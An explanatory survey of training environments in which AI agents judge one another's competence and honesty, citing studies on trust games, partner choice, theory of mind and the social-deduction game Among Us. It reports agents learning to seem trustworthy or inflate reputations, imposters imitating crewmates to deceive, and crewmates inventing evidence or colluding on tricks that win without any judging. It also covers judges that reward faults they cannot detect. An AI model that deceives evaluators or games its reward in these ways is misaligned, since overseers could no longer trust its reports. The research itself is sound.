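# Training environments in which AI agents judge each other's competence and character

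## What it means to train agents by having them judge one another

An AI agent that works with other agents has to decide how far to rely on them. Some researchers build training environments around that decision, rewarding one agent for working out which of the others are competent and which are honest, and rewarding the others for being chosen or believed. The judge is the agent, model or person doing the assessing, and the judged agent is the one being assessed. Designers hope this training makes judges discerning and judged agents trustworthy, but it may instead produce judged agents that are good at seeming trustworthy. Very few experiments train both sides together, and much of the evidence comes from studies that only measure how already trained models behave.

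One of those measurement studies, *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), illustrates the decision by putting language models into an escape-room game for four agents. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team needs all four answers to form the password. An agent can see who has endorsed an answer to someone else's puzzle, but not the answer itself. In each round it may pass, pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it itself, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score.

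Agent A can rely on D's answer for free and risk dying if it is wrong, or pay to check it, which is called verification. Chen scripted D and had the same model play the other three agents. When D was right in every game, Claude Opus 4.6 cut its checks to 1.3 per game, compared with 4.9 for the same model with no memory of earlier games. Memory made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which made 6.2 checks per game without it and 5.7 with it. In the games where D sometimes failed, 99% of Gemini's deaths came from the penalty for not volunteering, and almost none came from trusting a wrong answer.

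A check is worthwhile only if its result might change what the judge does next, so a judge that checks heavily may look more prudent than it is. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios simple enough for them to calculate the best action at every step. In one, a team could pay 0.30 to test a junior source, though the test would reduce the team's expected loss by only 0.046. Six of the seven models paid for the test. The seventh, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose the best action at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so the failure isn't inherent to language models.

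Chen's agents can't drop D and work with somebody else, an option that people in their place would want. Partner choice, a rule that lets agents decide whom they interact with, would change D's situation considerably, because D could then lose partners.

### From a game to a training environment

The models in Chen's game carry notes from one game to the next, but their underlying networks don't change, as they would in training. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) used a small video game called Coins for their experiments in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, and it is a convenient example of how training changes a network.

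Two players, each with a colour, move around a room in which coloured coins appear. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Each player is an agent, a program that observes the room and chooses moves. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into moves, here a neural network, and its reward is the points it gets. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that moves which brought more reward than expected become more likely. McKee and colleagues trained agents this way for 50 million steps each, without programming any greedy moves. Agents with no stake in the other player's points quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to leave the other player's coins alone. Their joint score ended around zero because a coin in one's own colour adds 1 to the joint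 total, a coin in the other's colour subtracts 1, and an agent that collects indiscriminately picks up about as many of each.

These agents learned by self-play, meaning that each trained against copies of itself. This is practical because an agent's opponent improves as the agent does, without extra work.

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, built a general account on this observation. They imagine a solitary player who places black stones on a Go board to enclose as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns this into Go, which people have played for millennia. Whenever one player changes strategy, the best reply changes for the other, who then has a new task. They call a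 sequence of tasks that arises this way an autocurriculum.

Successive versions of an agent are not guaranteed to improve. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one and loses to another, so learners can cycle through them forever. Similarly, a network may forget what it learned and lose to an old version that its predecessors could beat. Developers therefore tend to make agents play a large and varied set of older versions as well, which is part of the reason for league training.

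Suppose that every agent in Chen's game, including D, learned by reinforcement, and that D earned a reward whenever the others relied on its answer. D could earn it by being right, but it could also exploit a habit of the models Chen tested. When they had no history to go on, they always checked the first or second puzzle in the opening round and checked the fourth, which is D's, only later. D could then learn not to bother being right early on. The others would do better to check the fourth puzzle first, and D would need a new strategy. This would be an autocurriculum in judging, but whether it ends in an honest D depends on details of the game.

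### Competence and character

Agents A, B and C cannot tell whether a wrong answer from D is an honest mistake or sabotage, because they see only conflicting endorsements and dead volunteers. The difference hardly matters for a single password, but it matters for the next game, because an agent that made an honest mistake needs help or an easier puzzle, while a saboteur will do more damage the more capable it is.

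Competence is an agent's ability to do what others rely on it to do. Character is its stable motives and honesty, and the evidence for it is what the agent does when it could gain by letting others down. People judge each other along similar lines. According to *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007), a social animal that meets another must immediately determine whether the other intends good or harm, and then whether it can act on that intention. Psychologists call these two dimensions warmth and competence.

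Warmth includes more than character, though. *Navigating the Social World* (Abele, Ellemers and colleagues, 2021), a joint paper by the proponents of five competing models of social judgement, divides warmth into friendliness and morality. One of the five models treats friendliness as surface demeanour and morality as deep-level intention. On that model, morality reveals a person's true character and should weigh most when others decide whether to depend on them. A swindler can be friendly, so a judge that learned to reward friendliness would reward the part of warmth that is easier to fake.

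In the Coins experiments, people judged artificial agents on these dimensions. McKee and colleagues made four agents by varying two settings. One setting determined whether an agent valued only its own reward or the other player's as well. The other, a "trembling hand", made an agent clumsy by overriding half of its chosen moves. Together the settings amount to a hidden type, meaning the competence and motives that the designers give an agent and do not show to the others. In two studies, of 101 and 99 people, participants played with all four agents, rated them and said which they preferred. In a third, 301 people each played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play another round with it or alone.

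People preferred partners they saw as warm. In the third study, the odds of choosing another round roughly doubled with each unit of perceived warmth. Perceived competence mattered much less. It counted slightly against a partner in the first two studies and had no significant link with the choice in the third. Participants also preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled selfish one.

The researchers had not expected this and leave the mechanism open. One plausible explanation is that a skilled selfish partner takes more of the coins that ought to be yours. Other research suggests that people do value ability. *Multiple Reputations*, a review of research on reputation, reports that people prefer to cooperate with partners who have a reputation for warmth, and also with those who have a reputation for competence. It adds that most studies examined the two traits separately, and that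 their relative importance may depend on the task.

The agents had already finished training, so they did not learn from the participants' choices. The experiments therefore test what human judges reward, not how those rewards would change an agent that learned from them. If the first two studies are a guide, training on people's preferences in Coins would strongly reward an agent for seeming warm and slightly reward it for seeming inept.

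Research on teams of people and machines draws a similar distinction. In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) argue that before relying on a person, an artificial agent should believe both that the person can do the task and that they will. They connect these beliefs to a standard model from organisational psychology in which trustworthiness rests on ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the one who trusts) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). Ability bears on whether the person can do the task, and all three bear on whether they will.

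An observer can't see these qualities directly and has to infer them from behaviour. In an experiment by Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 54 people collected products in a simulated supermarket alongside simple artificial agents. Cues of ability, benevolence and integrity were related to trustworthiness, but the players' strategy and how they weighed drawbacks against benefits mattered more. This makes it harder to judge character from behaviour. Someone who fails to turn up may be unreliable, or may have worked out that the errand wasn't worth the walk. Turning up also reveals very little about a person's character when it takes no effort.

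### Where the judge stands

A judge can be a player in the game, the source of other agents' reward, or both, and its role determines which agents bear the consequences of its mistakes.

A player judge assesses others because its own result depends on them. Chen's agents and the people who played Coins are in this position. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), negotiating agents assess their counterparts after each game and identify a covert adversary within a few games. These studies measure such judgments, while *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) trains models to identify their most reliable peers from past interactions. This skill improved steadily over training in two small Qwen models.

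*CONSCIENTIA* (2026) trains both sides over repeated rounds. Its Blue agents try to cross a simplified New York, its Red agents try to persuade them to take routes lined with billboards, and no agent can see which side another is on. The Blue agents learn some selective trust but remain highly vulnerable to persuasion. This group also includes hidden-role games such as Mafia, in which players must find out who is secretly working against them, Bowen Baker's 2020 work on reciprocity, most experiments on partner choice, and the oversight games in which Joshua Engels and colleagues set weaker models against stronger ones.

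A reward judge scores an agent's work without taking part in the task, and training pushes the agent towards whatever scores well. One example is the judge in debate, who picks the winner between two models arguing opposite sides of a question. Another is the evaluator in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), which writes weighted criteria for a set of answers and is trained in alternation with the model that produces them. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge together with a model that sets problems and a model that solves them.

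The combined position is rarer. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) comes closest. In it, a Proposer writes questions, a Solver answers them, and a Judge scores both without access to correct answers. The Judge also learns, and has its own reward, but an important part of that reward is for producing output that a program can parse, which doesn't ensure that the scores are accurate.

Some relevant work fits none of these positions. Machine Theory of Mind trains a network to predict other agents' behavior by watching them. The network has no effect on those agents, so the work can show that judging is learnable, but it gives the agents no reason to change their behavior.

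### Three difficulties

The judge and the agent it judges have to stay comparably capable. If the judge catches every deception, or none, neither side gets a useful signal. Self-play solves this in Go because both players do the same job. Judging and being judged are different jobs, so a copy of a good deceiver isn't necessarily a good detector. *J-Zero* describes a case where the balance failed. A version with a frozen judge kept pace with the full system until the solver reached the limit of the judge's ability. After that, the judge's rewards no longer separated good answers from bad.

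It is also hard to recreate the social pressures that reward trustworthiness. Among people, these pressures come partly from partner choice and more from reputation, which is information about past conduct that reaches those who did not witness it. In *Multi-agent safety*, an early statement of the problem from 2020, Richard Ngo argued that the strongest pressures on agents trained together would come more from their interaction than from the reward function. He described the proposals in the series it opened, *Shaping safer goals*, as speculative brainstorming. Leibo and colleagues point out that agents may also look for ways to inflate their reputations falsely.

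The capability gap is the difference in relevant ability between a judge and the agent it judges. When the gap favours the judged agent, the judge may reward faults it cannot see. Adding a second judge to check the first raises the same problem for the second judge; Leibo and colleagues ask who watches the watchmen in connection with institutions that police their members. How bad this gets depends on the judge's position. In Chen's game, an agent that volunteers a wrong answer dies, so the agent that misplaced its trust bears the consequences. A reward judge that gives a wrong answer a high score may lose nothing, and the next round of training makes that answer more common.

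## Building an environment in which skill and motive differ and checking costs something

A judge can learn to tell incompetent partners from dishonest ones only if it meets both in training. If every training partner is competent and a few are dishonest, the best policy is to treat any mistake as deliberate, and the judge will keep doing this with partners that make honest mistakes. Designers therefore have to vary skill and motive separately. They also have to decide what the judge can see, whether it meets the same partners again, and how heavily it is penalized for checking or for trusting the wrong agent.

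### Giving agents different skills

The simplest way to make an agent less able is to script its mistakes. D, the partner in Chen's escape room, answers wrongly in a fixed list of games, much as the "trembling hand" in Coins overrode half an agent's moves. With a script, the designer knows exactly how reliable the partner is and can work out what a good judge would do.

Chu and Huang also let a partner's skill vary by task. In one scenario, a partner does a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another of type X. A software change after the first job affects only the partner's work on X, so the result on Y is no evidence about the last job. A judge that kept one overall score per partner would wrongly count it.

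Agents also fail in different ways. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 decision problems in which a main agent collects facts from several specialists, each with private records. It varies how one specialist replies while keeping the problem and its correct answer the same. The specialist might report on April when the question concerned March, give a true answer that is too vague to use, such as "5–30 years" of experience where the rule requires 12, or miss the first request. None of these failures is deceptive, so the benchmark tests only competence, and it measures models without training them.

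GPT-5.6 Sol, one of thirteen models tested, solved 98.7% of the problems when its specialists were reliable and 45.8% when one answered about the wrong thing. Claude Opus 5 fell from 96.7% to 90.7%. In more than half of its attempts with a misaligned specialist, Sol never asked a corrective question. Yet Sol made nearly perfect choices in Chu and Huang's scenarios, where the prompt includes the rules that govern each partner's performance. Noticing that a partner is unreliable seems to be a different skill from deciding what to do about it, and agents get no practice at noticing in an environment where they are given each partner's odds of success.

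### Giving agents different motives

Designers can script motives too. In the trust game of *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026), an agent chooses how much to invest in each of four partners and sees only whether they cooperate or defect. Each partner has a hidden type (cooperator, reciprocator, exploiter or random) and a hidden stance towards the agent (trusting, neutral or hostile) that shifts with the agent's investments. A defection may therefore come from the partner's lasting type, which is the closest thing to character in this game, or from a stance that the agent's own behaviour helped to produce.

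A scripted exploiter never gets better at exploiting. If partners are to learn, the designer has to give them motives through the reward, as *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) does. At the start of each training episode, the method splits the agents into random groups and draws the weights each agent gives to its own points and to those of its group members. Each agent's weights add up to 1. Agent i's reward is the sum of T_ij × r_j over all agents j, where r_j is what agent j earns in the original game and T_ij is the weight agent i puts on it.

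The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this affects motives. In Baker's version, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get nothing, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator it exploits loses 2. Suppose an agent puts weight w on its own points and 1 − w on its partner's. In a single round, whatever its partner does, it does better to cooperate if w is below two-thirds and to defect if w is above that. So the same network can have good reason to help its partner in one episode and exploit its partner in the next.

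Each agent sees every weight with random error added, and is told how large its errors are likely to be. Baker's method draws the size of the error separately for each agent and each relationship, so one agent may know that the two are allies while the other can't tell. Baker reasoned that the uncertain agent has to watch what its partner does and respond to it.

For the tests, Baker removed the shared rewards and the noise, so each agent played the original game for its own points. Agents that had trained selfishly defected against each other. Agents trained with the random preferences cooperated with each other, and they defected more against a program that always defects than against one that always cooperates. Uncertainty made this reciprocity more stable. Reciprocity never appeared when allies shared rewards equally and everyone could see who the allies were.

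In a version with three agents, two play each round while the third watches. Baker had one agent only watch until the last round, when it played with a partner for the first time. The watching agent defected more often if it had seen that partner defect against the other agent. Neither the selfish agents nor those trained without noise learned to do this. Memory over longer periods was less reliable. After a few friendly rounds with one agent, a trained agent cooperated with it more than with a known defector, by up to 60% in some runs, but only if its training had included many games against older versions of the agents.

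Agents also formed teams. In *Oasis*, a survival game with enough food for two of the three agents, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, a sign that the other two had joined forces to keep it from the food. This kind of reciprocity isn't the same as goodwill, and it took a lot of training to produce. In *Oasis*, 1,000 training iterations took about 3.8 million episodes. Baker wrote that the method was "not a silver bullet", and that later trials with hostile preferences, in which agents gain from others' losses, had produced reputations much more stably.

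Baker's experiments train agents in both roles, since every agent judges and is judged. They vary motive but keep skill nearly constant, because all the agents run the same network, apart from an occasional older version of it. They also don't show what the agents would do if they could betray a partner safely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma games, no agent knew when the episode would end, so a partner might always get the chance to retaliate. Cooperating under those conditions is a sensible policy, so it is weaker evidence of character than cooperating when betrayal is safe.

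### What a judge sees and remembers

A judge that could see its partner's type directly would not need to infer it, and a judge that saw only the final result might have no evidence to infer it from. In the escape room, the only signs of a mistake by D are conflicting endorsements and dead volunteers. Conflicting endorsements point to a particular puzzle, while a dead volunteer shows only that some part of the password was wrong.

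Too much information can also keep a model from learning to use track records. *Epistemic Context Learning* trained small models alongside two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and showed them five earlier rounds. At test time it switched the peers, so that the one with the perfect record gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on track records would have followed that peer and done badly. But when the peers' current reasoning was visible, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. It had learned to compare the two arguments and largely ignore who was making them.

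That worked well on these problems as long as one peer was right. When both were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%, so it wasn't doing much checking of its own either. A designer who wants the judge to learn from records has to block this shortcut. The method in *Epistemic Context Learning* shows the model the history alone and makes it assess its peers, and only then shows it the new question.

Records are useful only if a name keeps referring to the same agent. In Chen's game, D always holds the fourth puzzle, so an agent with memory can connect the fourth answer in one game with the fourth answer in the next. But if names persist throughout training, a network may memorise that D is reliable, which doesn't help it judge strangers. Baker avoided this by drawing new relationships for every episode. The agents' networks have a memory that lasts through an episode, so they can learn how to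 judge a partner but can't carry their judgment of a particular partner into the next episode.

### When a check is worth its price

Suppose that a partner is right with probability r, that relying on a wrong answer costs L, and that a check costs k and always reveals the truth in time. Relying on the partner without checking has an expected cost of (1 − r)L. Checking costs k whatever it turns up. Checking therefore pays when

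(1 − r)L > k.

If a check deducts 1 point from the judge's reward and accepting a wrong answer deducts 20, checking is worthwhile only when the partner's reliability r is below 95%. A judge that checks a 99% reliable partner gives up 1 point to avoid an expected loss of 0.2. A less able judge has less reason to check. If it recognises only half of the wrong answers it checks, the expected benefit halves, and checking is worthwhile only when r is below 90%.

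The payoff an agent gives up to check its partner's moves also affects which strategies survive. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) uses a mathematical model of populations in which successful strategies spread. Tit-for-tat, which copies its partner's last move and so must check every round, did well when checking didn't reduce its payoff. As the reduction grew, tit-for-tat lost ground to a strategy that cooperates and checks less often once it trusts its partner. When the reduction was very large, most of the population always defected. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), which uses the same idea of trust, found that trust-based strategies promoted cooperation most where the temptation to defect was large. The strategies in both studies follow fixed rules, so the results show which rules spread, not what a neural network would learn.

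The simple inequality leaves out what a judge learns for next time. Chu and Huang included this by adding each action's immediate cost to the expected cost of playing well afterwards, given what the action reveals. In one of their scenarios, an agent can book the routes proposed by two advisers or rely on one of them. Booking both has a slightly lower immediate cost, 1.837 against 1.860, but reveals only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, and lowers the expected total over three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681.

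Fifteen of the scenarios had this structure. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the immediately cheaper option in all fifteen and Claude Sonnet 5 in fourteen, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Seven of the scenarios had a counterpart that offered an explicit audit instead, and Sonnet bought the audit in all seven, so it was willing to pay for information. An environment in which agents can learn about a partner only through an explicit check will not expose this weakness.

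The inequality also treats r as fixed, which is a bigger problem for training. Suppose the judge stops checking once the partner is right 95% of the time, and the partner learns from rewards it earns by being relied on. The partner then has no incentive to improve beyond 95%. A partner with bad motives may not even have a single r. It could be right whenever little is at stake and fail on the one occasion when L is large enough to make betrayal worthwhile. A judge that estimated r from the low-stakes rounds would be confident and wrong. To teach a judge about character, an environment therefore has to include rounds in which the partner stands to gain by letting the judge down.

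### The escape-room study

In Chen's game, a check can cost an agent more than the one-coin fee, because it also uses up a round. A wrong password costs the volunteer whatever it has left, so L is at most four coins. By the simple inequality, an agent that doubts only D's answer should check it if r is below 75%. But if the others also hold back that round, one of the four agents dies. The agent that checked then has a three-quarters chance of surviving with its three remaining coins, so its expected score is at most 2.25, while volunteering at once is worth 4r. In that case, checking is the better choice only if r is below about 56%.

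Some models check more than others regardless of partner, so a raw count of checks confounds trust with general caution. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. The baseline used at least 50 separate games per model in which D was correct. The study covered two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With memory on, each model had five runs in which D was always right and ten runs of eleven games on each of five failure schedules.

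The table gives the average number of checks per game. One agent can make only four, so the counts cover the three agents together. When D has failed, the counts include only the games in which it was right.

| Model in Chen's study | No memory | D always right | D wrong in first game only | Share of checks aimed at D, without memory and after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24%, 25% |
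| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24%, 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7%, 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3%, 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26%, 22% |

Four of the models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85% when D was always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash made no significant cut. The paper marks GPT-5.4-mini's smaller drop as statistically significant in one place and as not significant in another.

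Chen interprets the drop as trust in a proven partner, and argues that a model that had only learned that checks are costly would have cut back regardless of D's record. This argument is partly persuasive, but much of the drop had little to do with D. Opus made about 3.5 fewer checks per game, and multiplying the counts by the share aimed at D suggests that about 2.5 of those were checks on the other agents, which were copies of Opus. The models may have learned that the whole team's routine worked.

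After D failed, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed far more of their checks at D, while Opus and Sonnet kept spreading theirs over the whole team, including agents that had made no mistake. When D failed only in the first game, Opus checked more than it did with a flawless D, though still much less than it did without memory, and Sonnet checked no more than it did with a flawless D. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game and Sonnet 2.9, both more than with a flawless D.

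Trust recovered more slowly than it had first built up, and after eleven games most models still checked D more than they checked a D that had never failed. Chen found that two failures in a row did more lasting damage than two spread apart. When D failed in the first two games, Sonnet later aimed 57% of its checks at D, compared with 24% when D failed in games one and five. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. But when D failed in games four and five, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at D, less than after the scattered failures. Chen suggests that the three good games at the start partly protected D, though the effect was weaker in Sonnet. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the opposite. In the last three games, they aimed more of their checks at a D that had failed after a good start than at one that had failed from the beginning.

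Checking too much hurt performance. In the runs with failures, Flash's agents spent just under two of their four coins each on checks, and 56% of them died, nearly all because nobody volunteered. GPT-5.1 made a third as many checks and volunteered about twice as often, and 16% of its agents died. It had the best score in every condition, from 3.8 coins per agent with a flawless D to 2.6 when D failed three times in a row. Among the other models, no single level of trust was best. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost as well as GPT-5.1 with a flawless D but fell to 1.9 after two failures in a row, while Sonnet fell from 3.1 to 2.7. The six models differ in many other ways, so it's unclear from these scores how much of the difference is due to trust.

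The study measures models but does not train them. D has no motive for its errors, since it gains nothing from a wrong answer. It also cannot react when others stop checking, so the game tests trust in its reliability, not its character. If D were trying to kill the others, it might well answer correctly for three games and then fail, as one of the schedules scripts it to do.

### Trust as a rule of the game

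In the escape room, an agent has to infer from what happens how much to trust D. In some other environments, the program calculates trust for the agents. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) offers twenty environments for agents that both cooperate and compete, and in some of them trust is a number between 0 and 1 that the program updates after every step. Let T be one agent's trust in another, and let s, between −1 and 1, measure how far the other's cooperation was above or below its baseline. When s is positive, T rises by 0.10 × s × (1 − T). When s is negative, T falls by 0.30 × |s| × T.

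Pant and Yu describe this as trust that erodes three times faster than it builds, a ratio they chose to match research on human relationships. The ratio is three only when trust is 0.5. At a trust of 0.8, the largest possible gain is 0.02 and the largest loss is 0.24. Such a loss leaves trust at 0.56, and the betrayer then needs about eight fully cooperative steps to restore it. At 0.2, the largest gain is 0.08 and the largest loss is 0.06, so an agent with low trust can regain it faster than lose it. A second number, reputation, follows trust but changes more slowly.

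These numbers affect what the agents earn. In *TrustDilemma*, two agents repeatedly divide an endowment between joint work and themselves, and the game ends early if trust collapses. In *ReputationMarket*, five agents trade while everyone's reputation is public. Pant and Yu trained sixteen learning algorithms on all twenty environments, so their agents, unlike Chen's, learn under the pressure of being trusted or distrusted.

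The agents learn to manage a score. The formula bases trust only on how much an agent cooperates, so an agent that cooperates in order to exploit its partner later gains as much trust as one that means well. This is useful for studying how agents respond to a judge whose rules never change, but it gives no agent practice at judging.

Like Baker's method, Coopetition-Gym uses a table of weights for how much each agent's payoff matters to another. Each agent can normally see its own row, but a designer can hide the table so that agents have to infer the weights from how the others play. Pant and Yu kept the table visible throughout their study.

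*In Trust We Survive* (2026) takes a middle course by building trust into the agents instead of the rules. Each agent keeps a running summary of how supportive or hostile its recent interactions have been, and becomes more cooperative when the summary is good and more defensive when it is bad. Compared with agents that lacked this mechanism, these agents depleted shared resources less and earned at least as much individually. Their judgement depends on how others treat them, but the designers decided in advance what it would track. A partner that behaved well only to make them less defensive would look supportive until it turned hostile.

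## How agents learn to infer another agent's skill and motives

Suppose, for illustration, that a judge's partner is either unskilled or a cheat. An unskilled partner gets 30% of its answers wrong, whatever is at stake. A cheat gets 60% wrong when it gains from a wrong answer and 5% wrong otherwise. The judge starts by thinking the two are equally likely, then sees two wrong answers.

If both errors profited the partner, the chance of seeing them was 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with a cheat and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with an unskilled partner. Bayes' rule weights each explanation by how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true, so the probability that the partner is a cheat is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.09), or 80%. If only one of the errors was profitable, the chance is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 with a cheat and still 0.09 with an unskilled partner, so the probability of a cheat is 25%.

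A judge that only counted errors would miss the difference. If wrong answers benefit the cheat in half of the rounds, it errs 32.5% of the time overall, and the judge would need well over a thousand rounds to distinguish that rate from 30%. If wrong answers benefited the cheat in every round, it would err 60% of the time, and the judge could never distinguish it from an honest partner with the same error rate. The environment therefore has to vary whether errors benefit the agent, which Chen's escape room does not do, and the judge has to be able to see when they did.

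Right answers are evidence too. When a partner would have gained from a wrong answer, a right one makes it less likely that the partner is a cheat, because cheats answer correctly only 40% of the time in that situation. When the partner would not have gained, a right answer makes it slightly more likely that the partner is a cheat, because cheats then answer correctly 95% of the time and unskilled partners 70%. All the skilled partners in this example are cheats, so a judge trained on these partners would learn to suspect anyone skilled. This is another reason to vary skill and motive separately.

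The judge in the example also knows how often each kind of partner makes mistakes, but a judge in a training environment has to learn that from the partners it meets.

### Learning to predict strangers

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) showed that a neural network, ToMnet, can learn this kind of inference from examples. Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. ToMnet observes agents that move around small grid mazes and collect objects. Given a few past episodes of an agent it has not observed before, it predicts what that agent will do in a new maze, without access to that agent's goals or control program.

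ToMnet has three parts, which train together:

- The character net turns each past episode into a list of numbers and adds the lists up to form a summary of the agent.
- The mental state net takes this summary and the agent's moves so far in the current maze, and forms a second summary, of the agent's present state.
- The prediction net combines both summaries with the current layout of the maze. It outputs the probability of each next move, and in some experiments also which object the agent will take and where it will spend its time.

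Training rewards only accurate predictions, so the summaries come to contain whatever helps with prediction. In this design, "character" means any lasting trait that distinguishes one agent from another, including how well it can see, so the term covers competence as well as motives.

The simplest experiment used agents that chose their moves at random, each with its own fixed probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues created some populations in which agents nearly always repeated one move, and others in which they varied their moves more. ToMnet's predictions were close to the best possible for the population it trained on, and worse for agents from a different one. When it trained on a mixture, its predictions allowed for both kinds. A judge's initial predictions about an unfamiliar agent therefore depend on the agents it met in training, and a judge that rarely met cheats would need more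 evidence to recognise one.

Other agents had a favourite among four objects. Most received a small penalty for each step, but for a fifth of them the penalty was fifty times as large, so they usually took whatever was nearest. If an agent made a long detour to reach an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again from anywhere in the maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction was less certain, since convenience would explain the choice equally well. As with the cheat's errors in the example above, behaviour reveals a motive only if the other explanations would have predicted different behaviour.

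Another experiment varied both ability and preference, using agents trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and predicted the behaviour of another 120. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited how much information the character summary could hold, two of its dimensions tracked the kind of agent and another two tracked its favourite object, although the network had not been explicitly trained to separate ability from preference. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, those that followed the walls clockwise and those that followed them anticlockwise.

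For blind agents, the part of the summary that tracked the favourite object stayed at its default value. A blind agent cannot seek out what it prefers, so its behaviour doesn't reveal its preference. The same should hold for character, because a judge can't tell whether a partner would betray it if the partner is too inept to do so.

ToMnet also learned that agents may act on false beliefs. In some mazes, objects occasionally swapped places out of the agent's sight, and the agent kept heading for the old location. ToMnet learned to allow for this even though it could see the whole maze. An agent that judges others' honesty needs to do the same, because a partner that passes on outdated information may look like a liar to anyone who knows the truth.

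The agents ToMnet observed gained nothing by misleading it, which made its task easier. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), later systems such as Trait-ToM and ToMnet-G kept ToMnet's three-part design. Trait-ToM stores what it learns about an agent in "fast weights", temporary changes to a network's connections, instead of in a list of numbers.

### Learning to find the imposter

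Hidden-role games give some agents a reason to mislead. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) uses a text version of *Among Us*, in which four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms while an imposter tries to kill them. Players see only what happens in their own room, and a crewmate sees nothing while it works on a task. When a crewmate reports a body, every living player speaks twice and then votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their tasks.

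A crewmate learns little about judging other players from a reward for winning. It may vote for the imposter and lose because the others voted differently, or vote for an innocent player and win anyway. When the researchers took a model that had already learned to identify imposters and trained it on rewards from the game alone, it soon lost that ability and voted for every player with equal probability.

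They therefore added separate training signals for listening and speaking. Before the discussion and after every message, the environment queries each living crewmate for its vote and records the probability p that it gives to the true imposter. The listening signal is the loss −log p, which training minimizes. The loss is 0.69 if a crewmate gives the imposter a probability of 0.5, and 2.3 if it gives 0.1. Strictly speaking, this is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, because the environment supplies the right answer.

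No correct answer exists for what a crewmate should say, so crewmates learn to speak through a reward. Let B be the sum of the probabilities that all living crewmates assign to the true imposter. The speaker's reward is the change in B after its message. If three crewmates are alive and a message raises each one's probability from 0.3 to 0.5, the speaker earns 0.6. Imposters train with the sign reversed, so they gain when B falls.

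Learning to listen accounted for most of the improvement. With the listening loss alone, the accuracy of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 0.20 to 0.62, and a model with 7 billion parameters reached only 0.65. In full games, untrained models of both sizes won less than 20% of the time. Models trained by reinforcement learning on the game's rewards won much more often, and the full method doubled their win rate. Adding the speaking reward to the listening loss made relatively little difference, because crewmates that had learned to listen already tended to share their suspicions.

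Those results are for games against a fixed imposter. Sarkar and colleagues then trained crewmates and imposters in turn against earlier versions of each other. Imposters learned to imitate crewmates' speech and to accuse whoever accused them. The crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the run. This is one of the few experiments in which the judges learn while the agents they judge learn to evade them. However, it varies motive but not skill, so the crewmates get no practice at telling a saboteur from an incompetent crewmate.

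The crewmates in the experiment also found ways to win without judging anyone. When they all learned together, they sometimes settled on saying nothing during the discussion, so that the imposter was the only one to speak and everyone voted against it. In other runs, they all waited in the starting room and voted against anyone who left. Both tricks produced almost perfect win rates against the first imposters, but would fail against an imposter that knew about them. Sarkar and colleagues prevented these tricks by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed during training, so that it never picked up its teammates' habits.

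Another unsolved problem was that crewmates often invented evidence to get the right player ejected. The speaking reward does not distinguish a true observation from a false one that moves the other players' beliefs in the same direction, so training can make a crewmate better at judging other players but less honest. The researchers name truthfulness as a goal for future work.

### Rewarding the inference instead of the win

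*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used six hidden-information games to test a reward for winning. One language model learned while fixed models played the other roles. Its role changed from game to game, and it earned 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost.

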